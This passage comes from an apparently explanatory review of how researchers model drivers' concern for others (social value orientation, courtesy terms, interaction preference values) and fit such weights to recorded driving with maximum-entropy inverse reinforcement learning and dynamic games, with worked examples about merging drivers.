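| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | Their lead over the other |

Angles in between are also possible. When $\cos\varphi$ is positive, dividing the utility by it gives $r_1 + \tan\varphi\; r_2$ without changing which action is best. The social weight is therefore $\tan\varphi$, which is 0 for an egoistic driver, 1 for a prosocial one and −1 for a competitive one. An altruistic driver has no finite social weight, because their own reward has zero weight in the utility.

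Each driver in the model has their own angle, and the model computes a Nash equilibrium, whereas Sun and colleagues had one driver respond to the other's plan. Schwarting and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The model predicts that the oncoming driver will brake to let them turn if prosocial, but drive on if egoistic.

Schwarting and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a driver who maximised only their own reward would never brake for the turning car. Such a driver would brake for a car that had already pulled out, because a collision would hurt them too. A social term might be needed to explain why drivers brake earlier, while the other driver is still waiting. Schwarting and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic, and infer that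 a model with SVO will be more accurate than a selfish one. That would follow only if people treated strangers in traffic as they treat strangers in a money game.

### Where courtesy and SVO part ways

An SVO driver counts everything that happens to the other driver, including improvements. In the earlier example, Ana could cut in or merge behind Ben. Suppose she can also brake early and hold her lane open so that Ben gets past the slow traffic ahead of him, which costs her 5 and lowers his cost to 1. The table gives the totals that Ana would minimise, omitting the common factor $\cos\varphi$ from the SVO column.

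| Manoeuvre | Ana's own cost | Ben's cost | SVO | Courtesy, baseline 3 | Courtesy, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 2 | 5 | $2 + 5\tan\varphi$ | $2 + 2\lambda$ | $2 + 4\lambda$ |
| Merge behind | 4 | 3 | $4 + 3\tan\varphi$ | $4$ | $4 + 2\lambda$ |
| Help Ben pass | 5 | 1 | $5 + \tan\varphi$ | $5$ | $5$ |

Under SVO, cutting in and helping have equal cost when $2 + 5\tan\varphi = 5 + \tan\varphi$, which gives $\tan\varphi = 0.75$, or $\varphi \approx 37°$. Ana cuts in below that angle and helps above it. She never merges behind, because once she cares enough about Ben to give up cutting in, helping him has a lower cost than merging behind.

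Under the unchanged-course baseline of 3, a courteous Ana never helps, however large $\lambda$ becomes, because helping is 1 worse for her than merging behind and the courtesy term does not reward it.

With the helpful-car baseline, which is now 1, the floor at zero never applies. If $\lambda = \tan\varphi$, each total in the last column is therefore the SVO total minus $\lambda$. The two models then choose the same manoeuvre at any given planning step, provided they predict the same response from Ben. A difference can reappear when a researcher adds up the courtesy cost over a whole recorded manoeuvre and recomputes the baseline along the way. Different manoeuvres lead to situations with different baselines, so the subtracted amounts no longer cancel.

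SVO can also represent spite, which the courtesy term cannot. Suppose Ana could speed up and box Ben in, at a cost of 2.5 to herself and 7 to him. She would do it if $\tan\varphi$ were below −0.25, which means an angle below about −14°.

Recordings of drivers going out of their way to improve someone else's position could therefore separate SVO from courtesy measured against the unchanged-course baseline. One example is opening a gap for a car stuck at the end of an on-ramp, which Schwarting and colleagues say people do on highways. The players who gave up 25 units so that a stranger could gain 350 did something similar with money, although a dictator game has no obvious unchanged course to measure from.

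### When both drivers are considerate

Some researchers write the social weight without an angle. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, compare two versions:

$$r_1 + \alpha\, r_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\alpha)\, r_1 + \alpha\, r_2,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 in both. The first, which they take from earlier work by Andreoni and Miller, stops at equal concern for both drivers. The second runs all the way to complete altruism, and a given $\alpha$ in it amounts to a social weight of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

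The range matters when two drivers choose at the same time. In Geary and Gouk's example, a driver coming up behind a stopped vehicle wants to move into a lane where a second driver is travelling. Whoever goes first gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. If both try to go first they collide, and if both give way neither gets what they wanted. Under the first formula, a driver values going first at 1 and giving way at $\alpha$, so nobody strictly prefers to give way and the conflict is permanent. Under SVO, a driver prefers to give way if their angle is above 45°. If angles are spread evenly between 0° and 90°, both drivers want to go first in a quarter of pairings and both want to give way in another quarter, so Geary and Gouk calculate a conflict rate of one half.

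More concern for others therefore doesn't always make traffic smoother, since two very considerate drivers can each sit waiting for the other. Geary and Gouk's remedy is to have each driver count the other's satisfaction, including the satisfaction that the other takes in helping. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the drivers' overall values, then

$$V_1 = (1-\alpha_1)\,r_1 + \alpha_1 V_2, \qquad V_2 = (1-\alpha_2)\,r_2 + \alpha_2 V_1,$$

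and solving the pair gives

$$V_1 = \frac{(1-\alpha_1)\,r_1 + \alpha_1(1-\alpha_2)\,r_2}{1-\alpha_1\alpha_2}.$$

The factor $(1-\alpha_2)$ lowers the weight on the second driver's reward when that driver is also altruistic, since there is less point in giving way to someone who would rather let you go. In the example, this lowers the conflict rate to 0.39 and eliminates the cases in which both drivers want to give way, so the remaining conflicts are between drivers who both want to go first. The calculation assumes that each driver knows the other's $\alpha$, which strangers on a road can only guess.

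### A reward that belongs to both drivers

To use social value orientation (SVO), a researcher has to separate one driver's reward from the other's. This is easy for progress and comfort but harder for collision avoidance, which benefits both drivers and depends on what both do. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023) give this as their reason for replacing the other driver's reward with a group reward in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*.

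If a researcher kept SVO and put the collision into both drivers' rewards, a driver's angle would affect how cautious they are as well as how kind. If a crash lowers both rewards equally, its total weight in a driver's utility is $\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi$, which is 1 for an egoistic driver and about 1.41 for a prosocial one. For a competitive driver at −45° it is zero, because the crash doesn't change the difference between the two rewards. Schwarting and colleagues impose safety constraints separately, so their competitive drivers still keep clear of other cars.

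Zhao and colleagues call their measure the interaction preference value (IPV). It is also an angle, $\theta$, between −90° and 90°:

$$U = \cos\theta\; Z(R_I) + \sin\theta\; Z(R_G).$$

The individual reward, $R_I$, is the distance travelled along the driver's route minus a penalty for straying from it. $R_G$ is the group reward. The function $Z$ rescales each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that neither dominates merely because of its units. An IPV of 45° therefore gives equal weight to a typical variation in each reward, which does not necessarily give equal weight to the two drivers' interests.

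For the group reward, Zhao and colleagues use

$$R_G = (N - n + 1)\, d_n^{\,2},$$

where $N$ is the number of time steps in the plan, $n$ is the step at which the cars come closest and $d_n$ is their distance at that moment. Rewarding distance, instead of just the absence of a crash, keeps the modelled driver from settling for a near miss. The researchers intended the reward to favour delaying the conflict as well, but the first factor shrinks as $n$ grows, so the formula as published gives less reward to a later close approach at the same distance.

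A driver with an SVO of zero is egoistic but still has their own safety in their reward, whereas a driver with an IPV of zero attends only to progress and route, and would drive into another car if it stood in the way. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out hard safety constraints so that the model could represent collisions, and drivers who leave it to others to avoid them.

A positive IPV is therefore weak evidence of a social preference, since a driver who cared only about their own survival would also have one. The measure also misses some kindness. If Ana brakes to let Ben past slow traffic, IPV counts only any distance this puts between the cars, not the time Ben saves. IPV is better for describing who makes the effort to keep two cars apart than for explaining why.

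### What a single angle leaves out

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *SocialDriveGen* to generate traffic scenes with varied driver personalities for testing self-driving cars. They raise two objections to describing a driver by SVO alone.

One is that it confuses recklessness with selfishness. A selfish driver cares about their own safety and comfort but not about other people's, while a reckless one cares little about either. An angle records only the ratio between two weights, so it can't show that both are small. Tian and colleagues add a second parameter, written here as $\mu$:

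$$R_i = \mu\,\big(\cos\varphi\; R_i^{\text{int}} + \sin\varphi\; R_j^{\text{int}}\big) + R_i^{\text{task}}.$$

The "intrinsic" rewards $R^{\text{int}}$ cover safety, comfort and ordinary rule-following for driver $i$ and the other driver $j$. The task reward is for driver $i$'s goal, such as completing a lane change. With a small $\mu$, driver $i$ pursues the task with little regard for anyone's safety, including their own.

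In the generated scenes, lowering $\mu$ from 1 to 0.3 in otherwise selfish drivers raised the average task reward from 0.37 to 0.69. The reward also varied with $\varphi$, from 0.48 for prosocial drivers to 0.31 for competitive ones. Cars came within four seconds of a collision in 67% of scenes with selfish drivers, 64% with prosocial ones and 73% with competitive ones. These differences are small. The exact percentages match counts out of 55 scenes, so the gap between selfish and prosocial drivers would be only two scenes. Because the drivers were simulated, the results show that the two parameters can produce different behaviour, but not that real drivers differ along both.

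An alternative to adding a second parameter outside the angle is to let drivers differ in what they value for themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles...*, model highway merging with an SVO-based measure of cooperativeness and give each driver their own weights on personal objectives. In a model like this, a reckless driver can have a low weight on safety in their own reward. The objection is strongest against models in which everyone shares one reward function and only the angle varies, because the angle must then account for every other difference between drivers.

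Tian and colleagues also object that SVO applies to the other driver's entire reward, including goals that nobody else can see. Ana can tell that Ben would dislike braking hard, but not that he needs the next exit. Their model therefore includes a driver's concern for the other's safety and comfort, which anyone can infer, but not for the other's task.

The same objection applies to courtesy. In the right-turn simulation by Sun and colleagues, the car could yield to the human driver only because the human's intention to turn was available to the planner. But drivers reveal some of their goals through turn signals, their position in the lane, or being on an on-ramp that is about to end. Much everyday kindness on the road consists of helping with these goals. In Tian and colleagues' formula, even a fully prosocial Ana would spare Ben a sharp brake but would get no credit for letting him across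 to his exit.

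## Fitting the costs to recorded behaviour

A formula with a social weight can't predict behaviour until the weight has a value. Sun and colleagues and Schwarting and colleagues both learned cost functions from recorded driving with maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The method assigns a probability to everything a driver could have done, then searches for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

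### From costs to probabilities

The method starts from the usual weighted sum of features, written here as $C(u)$, where $u$ is the whole sequence of steering and acceleration in one manoeuvre. If drivers always chose the lowest cost, a single clumsy lane change could rule out every set of weights. Maximum-entropy IRL instead assumes that a manoeuvre becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises:

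$$P(u) = \frac{e^{-C(u)}}{\int e^{-C(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u}.$$

The integral runs over every sequence $\tilde u$ the driver could have chosen, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. An option that costs 1 more than another is about 37% as likely. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, note that such a driver is more predictable when a lot is at stake and more random when all the options are about equally good. The overall scale of the weights therefore matters here, since doubling them all makes the driver choose the best manoeuvre more consistently.

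The likelihood of a set of recordings is the product of the probabilities of the individual manoeuvres, and the fitted weights are those that maximise it. The method's name comes from another derivation of the same formula. Of all the probability distributions whose average features match the recordings, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is most spread out and assumes the least beyond those averages.

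We can try this by hand with Ana's three options from the comparison of courtesy and SVO. Cutting in costs her 2 and Ben 5, merging behind costs 4 and 3, and helping him pass costs 5 and 1. Suppose she has been in this situation ten times, and cut in six times, merged behind twice and helped twice. We know her own costs, so we only have to estimate the social weight $w$ on Ben's cost.

With $w = 0.5$, the three totals are 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5. Their negative exponentials are 0.0111, 0.0041 and 0.0041, which add up to 0.0193, so the probability of cutting in is 0.0111 divided by 0.0193, or 0.58. The other two options have a probability of 0.21 each. The likelihood of the ten recordings is $0.576^6 \times 0.212^4$, or about $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$. The same calculation for other weights gives:

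| Social weight $w$ | Cut in | Merge behind | Help Ben pass | Likelihood of the ten recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | $0.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | $0.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |

A weight of 0.5 makes the recordings about nine times as likely as a weight of zero. The likelihood peaks at a weight of about 0.47, where Ben's average cost in the model matches his average of 3.8 in the ten recordings. In maximum-entropy IRL, the averages match in this way for every feature at the best fit. If the model produces more of some cost than the recordings contain, that cost's weight is too low, and the fitting procedure raises it.

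The example assumes that the observer knows how consistent Ana is. If Ana were completely selfish but all her own costs were multiplied by 0.4, making her choices more erratic, the recordings would have a likelihood of $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$, which is almost as high. A good fit with a social weight is therefore not enough to show that she cares about Ben.

### Replacing the integral with a bell curve

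Real driving allows far more than three manoeuvres. One second of driving in steps of 0.1 seconds consists of ten steering values and ten acceleration values. Even with only ten possible settings for each value, there would be $10^{20}$ sequences to add up, and the sum would have to be repeated whenever the weights changed. According to Levine and Koltun, the work needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation. In their tests with a simulated robot arm, an older method that divided the possibilities into a grid became unworkable once the arm had more than two links.

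Their solution is to consider only sequences close to what the driver did. Near the recorded sequence $u$, they approximate the cost of another sequence $\tilde u$ by a quadratic function:

$$C(\tilde u) \approx C(u) + g^{\top}(\tilde u - u) + \tfrac12 (\tilde u - u)^{\top} H\, (\tilde u - u).$$

The gradient $g$ lists how steeply the cost changes with each control value, and the Hessian $H$ describes how those slopes themselves change. The exponential of a negative quadratic function is a Gaussian, or bell curve, and its integral has a known formula. When it replaces the original integral, $C(u)$ cancels out and leaves

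$$\log P(u) \approx -\tfrac12\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log |H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where $d$ is the number of control values and $|H|$ is the determinant of $H$. This is the Laplace approximation.

The gradient term penalises weights under which the driver could have lowered the cost by slightly adjusting the recorded manoeuvre. The determinant term favours weights under which the cost rises steeply on all sides of that manoeuvre. Without the determinant term, setting every weight to zero would give the best fit, because the cost function would be flat and its gradient would be zero everywhere.

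Suppose Ana chooses only the gap she leaves in front of Ben, $x$ metres. Her own cost is $\tfrac12(x-10)^2$ and Ben's is $\tfrac12(x-20)^2$, and she leaves 14 metres. The gradient of her total cost is $4 - 6w$ and the Hessian is $1 + w$. The gradient is zero at $w = 2/3$, the weight at which 14 metres minimises her total cost. The determinant term raises the estimate slightly, to 0.68, because a higher weight increases the curvature of the total cost. The approximation is exact here because the costs are quadratic.

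The method assumes that each demonstration is locally optimal, or nearly so, meaning that no small change would have improved it. The driver need not have picked the best manoeuvre overall. Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage, since a skilled driver might execute every turn perfectly but take a roundabout route. In a simulated navigation task with such examples, their method converged on the right behaviour, while older methods did not, however many examples they had.

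This is also a serious loss when estimating a social weight. If Ana pulls in ahead of Ben, the approximation compares her gap with slightly larger and smaller ones, but not with dropping in behind him. Her decision to go first, which may be the most revealing thing about her, affects the fit only through how she carried it out. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods that assume global optimality can learn more from each example when the assumption is true.

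Sun and colleagues used this approximation to fit their courtesy term. They also describe a further simplification, setting the gradient to zero at every recorded lane change. Taken literally, this would leave only the determinant term, which tends to favour large weights whatever the driver did. The formula needs the gradient to penalise weights that fit the recordings poorly.

The method also needs smooth features, and the courtesy term is not smooth everywhere. Under the unchanged-course baseline, the floor at zero creates a kink at the point where Ben starts to be worse off. A very courteous driver's behaviour may fall exactly at this kink, where the gradient doesn't exist.

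The formula is also undefined when a recorded manoeuvre lies on a ridge of the cost function instead of in a valley, which can easily happen with the search's starting weights. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that puts every recorded manoeuvre in a valley, then gradually reduce the feature's weight to zero. Computing time grows with the cube of the manoeuvre's length, or in proportion to the length if the researcher also approximates the car's motion by linear equations.

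Levine and Koltun tried the method on people in a driving simulator, and learned aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles from 13-second examples. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour, compared with 158.2 for the person in held-out recordings, and spent 12.5 seconds close in front of other cars, compared with 16.7. The learned tailgater was less accurate, averaging 97.5 kilometres per hour compared with the person's 115.3. The cost function for the aggressive style favours positions just ahead of other cars, so the learned driver cuts people off, and the function has no term for their inconvenience. A selfish cost function with the right features can therefore reproduce rudeness as well as caution.

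Researchers can also estimate the integral by sampling. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses Langevin sampling, which repeatedly nudges a trajectory towards lower cost while adding random noise, so that it samples lower-cost trajectories more often. This doesn't require a quadratic approximation, and the paper applies it to driving with one or several agents, including with neural-network cost functions. Each update of the weights needs new samples, so the paper also trains a second model to propose starting trajectories for the sampling.

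### When the other driver reacts

A social term complicates the fit because Ben's cost depends on how he responds to Ana. To calculate his cost under a different manoeuvre by Ana, the researcher has to assume how he would have reacted.

Suppose Ana leaves a gap of $s$ metres and Ben can brake to widen it by $b$ metres. He would like 10 metres but dislikes braking, so his cost is $(10 - s - b)^2 + b^2$. In the recording, Ana leaves 8 metres and Ben adds 1, which is his best response and gives him a cost of 2. If she had left 6 metres and he had still added 1, his cost would have been 10. If he had adapted to the smaller gap, he would have added 2 metres and had a cost of 8.

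The two calculations agree for very small changes in Ana's gap because Ben was already doing what was best for him. Holding his braking fixed in the Laplace approximation therefore gives the right gradient for his cost but twice the right curvature. Ana's own costs are more sensitive to this assumption. For example, the final distance between the cars changes as soon as Ben brakes differently.

Holding Ben's actions fixed is right if Ana treats his plan as given, as players do in a Nash equilibrium. Letting him adapt is right if she anticipates his reaction, as the leader does in a leader-follower game. The choice of game is therefore an assumption about how Ana thinks, and it can determine how considerate she appears.

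### One recording and several social weights

Suppose that Ana can go ahead or wait, and that Ben can brake or hold his speed. If she goes and he brakes, her cost is 2 and his is 5. If she waits and he holds his speed, her cost is 4 and his is 3. If she goes and he holds his speed, they nearly collide and each has a cost of 20. If she waits and he brakes unnecessarily, each has a cost of 4. The recording shows Ana waiting while Ben holds his speed.

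| Assumption about their reasoning | What Ben does if Ana goes | Social weight that makes waiting the better choice for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| One joint cost | Brakes | None to fit: both outcomes have a total cost of 7 |
| Ana leads, Ben follows | Brakes | Above 1 |
| Ben leads, Ana follows | Holds his speed | 0 is enough |
| Nash equilibrium in which Ana waits | Holds his speed | 0 is enough |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Brakes with some probability | 0 is enough if that probability is below 0.89 |

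A joint cost is the simplest assumption to compute with. Everyone minimises the same total, so the fit is an ordinary single-driver problem with twice as many control values. A direct Laplace calculation therefore takes roughly eight times as long. Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016) used IRL to make robots move acceptably among pedestrians, and Sun and colleagues place that work in this category. Adding Ben's cost to Ana's assumes in advance that both have a social weight of 1. If people are more selfish than that, the model will predict that they open gaps when they don't.

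The leader-follower game requires the follower's best response to every plan the leader might consider, so the fit contains one optimisation inside another. The game can also exaggerate the social weight. In the example model, Ana could have gone ahead safely because Ben would have braked. If she waited because she wasn't sure that he would, her caution will show up in the fit as concern for him. With Ben as the leader, the same recording is consistent with Ana being completely selfish. Schwarting and colleagues note that the order of arrival settles who leads at a four-way stop, but that in many traffic situations the leader is unclear.

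To save time, Sun and colleagues' planner approximates the leader-follower solution by optimising each driver's actions in turn while holding the other's fixed. If this process settles, the result is a Nash equilibrium, so the planner may lose the leader's advantage that the equations describe.

Schwarting and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium because it treats drivers symmetrically. Fitting it can take little computation, since each driver takes the others' actions as given and the researcher can read those actions off the recording. Their formula for learning rewards uses the recorded actions in this way. Prediction takes more computation because nobody's future actions are known. Optimising each driver's actions in turn can take too many steps, so they replace each driver's optimisation with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations stating that no small permitted change would improve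 the driver's outcome. A standard solver can then handle all the drivers' conditions and the safety constraints as a single problem.

These conditions rule out only small improvements. They also don't determine which of the merge's two equilibria occurs, so a solver may return either one depending on where it starts. A Nash model biases the fitted social weight in the opposite direction from a leader-follower model. If Ana knew that Ben would brake for her and waited out of kindness, a Nash model can explain her waiting by the threat of a collision, so her kindness is left out of the estimate.

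### Equilibrium between people who make mistakes

Nash equilibrium also assumes that people never err, which sits oddly with a fitting method built on the idea that they do. A quantal response equilibrium applies the exponential rule to everyone in the game. Ana's probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$P_A(a) = \frac{e^{-\bar C_A(a)/\gamma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\bar C_A(a')/\gamma}},$$

where $\bar C_A(a)$ is her expected cost, averaged over what Ben might do with his own probabilities. Ben's probabilities depend on Ana's in the same way, and in equilibrium the two sets are consistent with each other. The number $\gamma$ says how noisy people's choices are. As it falls to zero the players approach a Nash equilibrium, and as it grows they choose at random. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, cite laboratory experiments in which this model predicted people's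 choices well and Nash equilibrium was far off.

With $\gamma = 1$ and no social weight, the example has an equilibrium in which Ana almost never goes. Ben brakes needlessly 27% of the time, because braking adds only 1 to his cost compared with holding his speed, but he brakes too rarely for Ana to risk a collision. In another equilibrium, Ben almost always brakes and Ana goes 88% of the time. For the same selfish driver, the probability of the recorded wait is therefore close to 1 in the first equilibrium and 0.12 in the second. Allowing for mistakes makes the model more realistic but doesn't always settle who goes first. A single equilibrium remains only when there is enough noise.

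Every candidate social weight changes both drivers' probabilities, so the fitting procedure has to solve the game again for each one. If people are more consistent than the chosen $\gamma$ implies, the fit can compensate by increasing their weights, but increasing the weights doesn't correct for drivers' wrong beliefs about each other. A driver who overestimates how often others will brake looks more selfish than she is, because the equilibrium assumes her expectations are correct.

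### Fitting every driver's costs together

In these examples the observer knew Ben's cost function. In real recordings the observer knows neither Ben's nor Ana's, and a mistake about Ben's changes the observer's estimate of what Ana could have expected from him. An inverse dynamic game fits all the players' cost functions together, assuming that their recorded behaviour over time is a solution of the game those costs define.

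In *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019) extended the maximum-entropy method and the Laplace approximation to several players. They simulated two players who tilt the same beam to control a ball rolling on it. One player put a weight of 20 on the ball's position, and the other a weight of 1. When the players cooperated by minimising the sum of their costs, the fit gave each of them a weight of about 10.1. The total was roughly right, but the fitted weights did not show which player cared more about the ball's position.

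Even some of the combined weights were wrong. The one on the beam's angle came out at 1.2 instead of 11, yet the fitted costs reproduced the motion to within about 1%. A joint cost can therefore predict the behaviour of a pair of drivers well while being wrong about each driver individually.

Inga and colleagues fitted each cost function separately for players in a Nash equilibrium. When each player chose a whole plan at the start, the method recovered the two position weights as 19.7 and 1.03. However, it was much more sensitive to measurement errors than fitting a joint cost. With noise at about 3% of the signal's power, the largest error in the reconstructed controls was 61% of their peak value, compared with 1.6% for the joint cost. When the players instead reacted continuously to the state of the system, the error was almost 100%. That version also requires estimating each player's reaction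 rule before fitting the costs.

Noise is a practical concern for traffic data, because calculating accelerations from filmed positions magnifies small position errors. Inga and colleagues always fitted the type of game that had produced the data, so their experiments don't show how badly the methods fail when people reason differently.

Mehr and colleagues extended quantal response to games that unfold over time, in which the probability that a player chooses an action depends on the action's immediate cost plus the costs expected to follow. They proved that this is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which every player also benefits from keeping their own behaviour random. If motion is linear and costs are quadratic, each player's choice at every moment has a Gaussian distribution, which can be calculated exactly by working backwards from the end of the game. For cars,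 the algorithm repeatedly approximates the real game by one with linear motion and quadratic costs.

The fitting procedure starts with a guess at every player's weights, solves the game and generates sample trajectories. It then compares one player's average features with those in the recordings and adjusts that player's weights. It must solve the game again before moving on to the next player, because changing one player's costs also changes how the others behave. Mehr and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 for every player instead of estimating it.

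They compared this with fitting each player separately by Levine and Koltun's method, treating the others as moving obstacles. In simulations where two players tried to reach their goals without colliding, the joint procedure reproduced the distribution of the collision feature far better, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.04 instead of 1.77 in one task. The joint procedure had an advantage because the simulated players followed the equilibrium it assumes. Even so, separate fitting matched the control effort of all three players more closely in one of the two three-player tasks.

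The researchers also fitted cost functions without an explicit social term to 87 real merges at one on-ramp in China. The game model predicted the cars' positions more accurately than separate fitting did. It was less accurate for the distance between the merging car and the one behind it, which is central to judging courtesy. The recorded distance averaged 7.4 metres, compared with 8.7 from the game model and 7.0 from separate fitting.

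Direct methods solve the game after every adjustment to the weights. Indirect methods avoid solving it during the fit by finding the weights for which the recorded behaviour satisfies the conditions for an equilibrium. *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes and colleagues, 2025) presents an indirect method for players with linear motion, quadratic costs and random disturbances. The method first uses ordinary least squares to estimate how each player reacts to the current situation. Given those reactions, the equilibrium conditions become a set of linear equations for each player's weights. The last step estimates the size of the disturbances.

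In a simulated game with two players and 20 recorded runs, the whole calculation took 1.4 seconds with 20 time steps from each run and 16.8 seconds with all 500. Using all 500 steps reduced the error in the average controls from 6% to less than 0.01%. The equations determine each player's weights only up to a common factor, and even that requires every player to be able to influence every part of the system directly. Drivers don't meet this condition, because Ana can't steer Ben's car.

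The cost functions of Günther and colleagues can represent a social preference, because each player can have a weight on the other player's control effort. For two drivers, this weight could represent Ana's dislike of making Ben brake. In the simulation, however, the true weights were zero, so the results show only that the method can recover selfish costs.

Quadratic costs also represent collisions poorly, because the risk of collision matters a great deal when cars are close and hardly at all when they are far apart. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, handle collisions with a constraint shared by all players, such as a minimum distance. Their method separates a player's goals from the effect of the constraint, so it can in principle distinguish a driver who swerves because she wants to be elsewhere from one who swerves to avoid a crash. In 100 simulated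 three-player games, the recovered costs closely reproduced the original behaviour.

They assume that the constraint weighs equally on everyone. On the road, one driver may rely on the other to keep the cars apart, and a model with equal weights would have to represent that difference as a difference in the drivers' goals. The method also requires the drivers' complete rules of behaviour as input, which researchers would first have to estimate from recordings.

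Ren and Kamgarpour also examined what happens when an engineer applies fitted costs to vehicles that handle differently. They proved that, without the shared constraint, the resulting loss grows at most in proportion to small errors in the weights and in the description of the vehicles' motion. But the constant in this bound grows exponentially with the square of the number of time steps, so the bound is of little use for long manoeuvres. In a simulated intersection with three cars, the typical loss grew steadily up to an error level of 0.075 and much faster beyond it. At 0.1, the cars no longer followed their original paths through the intersection.

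## When data can separate concern for others from self-interest

A fitting procedure always returns some value for the social weight, even when a very different value would fit just as well. A parameter is identifiable if enough data could single out one value for it. If it isn't, more recordings of the same kind don't help, so the researcher has to find another kind of recording or assume part of the answer.

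### Two explanations for a wide gap

In the merge at the start, Ana might leave Ben plenty of room because she is considerate or because she is afraid of being hit. Suppose Ben is closing in at 5 metres per second and Ana holds her speed after pulling in. To avoid touching her, he has to brake at about 0.6 metres per second squared if she pulls in 20 metres ahead of him, 1.25 at 10 metres and 2.5 at 5 metres, so a courtesy term rises as the gap shrinks. A selfish penalty on closeness rises too. If it has the form $e^{-x/10}$ for a gap of $x$ metres, it goes from 0.14 to 0.37 and then 0.61 over the same gaps.

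In the earlier example where Ana left 14 metres, her own cost was $\tfrac12(x-10)^2$ and Ben's was $\tfrac12(x-20)^2$, and the fit gave her a social weight of about two thirds. Suppose that she also fears a collision, and that this fear has the same shape as Ben's cost, with a weight of $\theta$. With a social weight of $\lambda$, her total cost is

$$\tfrac12(x-10)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta+\lambda)(20-x)^2.$$

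Only the sum $\theta+\lambda$ affects her behaviour. She leaves 14 metres whether she is frightened and selfish ($\theta = 2/3$, $\lambda = 0$), fearless and kind ($\theta = 0$, $\lambda = 2/3$) or anything in between. With a million recordings of this merge, we could estimate the sum very precisely but still couldn't estimate $\theta$ and $\lambda$ separately.

Real features overlap less completely, so the data can separate them in principle, but only with many recordings. In maximum-entropy IRL, the precision of a weight depends on how its feature varies across the manoeuvres the driver could have chosen. If two features have a correlation of 0.95 across those manoeuvres, the variance of each estimated weight is about ten times what it would be without the correlation, so the researcher needs about ten times as many recordings for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.99, the factor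 is about 50. Because the features overlap, adding a courtesy term can also change the weights on selfish features, as it did in Sun and colleagues' fit to NGSIM.

Some situations separate concern for others from self-interest. In a slow queue that stretches past a side road, Ana can stop short of the junction and let Ben pull out. Nobody is likely to get hurt at walking pace, but she loses a place in the queue and he avoids a long wait. At a red light where drivers may turn right, a driver going straight can stay out of the lane others need for turning. Other situations involve risk but offer no chance to be courteous, such as choosing how far to stay from a concrete barrier or the car in front.

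Combining data from different situations can solve the problem in the example. Suppose that in a second situation Ana keeps 12 metres behind the car in front, and her own costs are the same but a longer gap benefits nobody else. Then $12 - 10 = \theta\,(20-12)$, so $\theta$ is 0.25 and the remaining 0.42 of the two thirds is her social weight. This assumes that she fears hitting a car as much as she fears being hit by one. It also leaves out other reasons for keeping a junction clear, such as habit or obeying a sign.

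### Watching the same person with different partners

An observer can also vary the partner instead of the situation. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved when this is enough to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others. In their model, the reward of agent $i$ in a group of $n$ is

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k.$$

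The intrinsic reward $r_i$ is what agent $i$ would pursue if it cared only about itself. The altruism level $\lambda_i$ is the weight it places on the average of the others' intrinsic rewards, and it is negative for an agent that wants to harm them.

One group is not enough even if the observer knows every altruism level, because behaviour depends on both what people want and what they expect to happen. Suppose Ana is on a slip road beside Ben, and signalling raises the chance that he opens a gap from 20% to 80%. Under the exponential rule, the log-odds that she signals are $d + 0.6V$, where $d$ is how much she likes signalling for its own sake and $V$ is what an open gap is worth to her. After many encounters, the observer finds that the log-odds are 2. Ana may like signalling and care nothing about gaps ($d=2$, $V=0$), or she may dislike signalling and value gaps highly ($d=-1$, $V=5$).

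Carla responds less to Ana's signals, which raise the chance of a gap only from 10% to 30%. Ana signals to her half the time, so the log-odds of her signaling are zero and $d + 0.2V = 0$. If a gap is worth the same to Ana whoever opens it, only $d=-1$ and $V=5$ fit both sets of encounters.

The general form of this ambiguity is called potential shaping. An observer can give every situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\phi(s)$ and add

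$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] - \phi(s)$$

to Ana's reward, where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount rate slightly below 1. This amounts to a bonus for entering a situation and a matching deduction for leaving it, so none of her choices change. But the expected next situation depends on how her partner reacts. A shaping term that cancels out when Ana is with Ben will usually fail to cancel when she is with Carla, and the observer can then rule it out.

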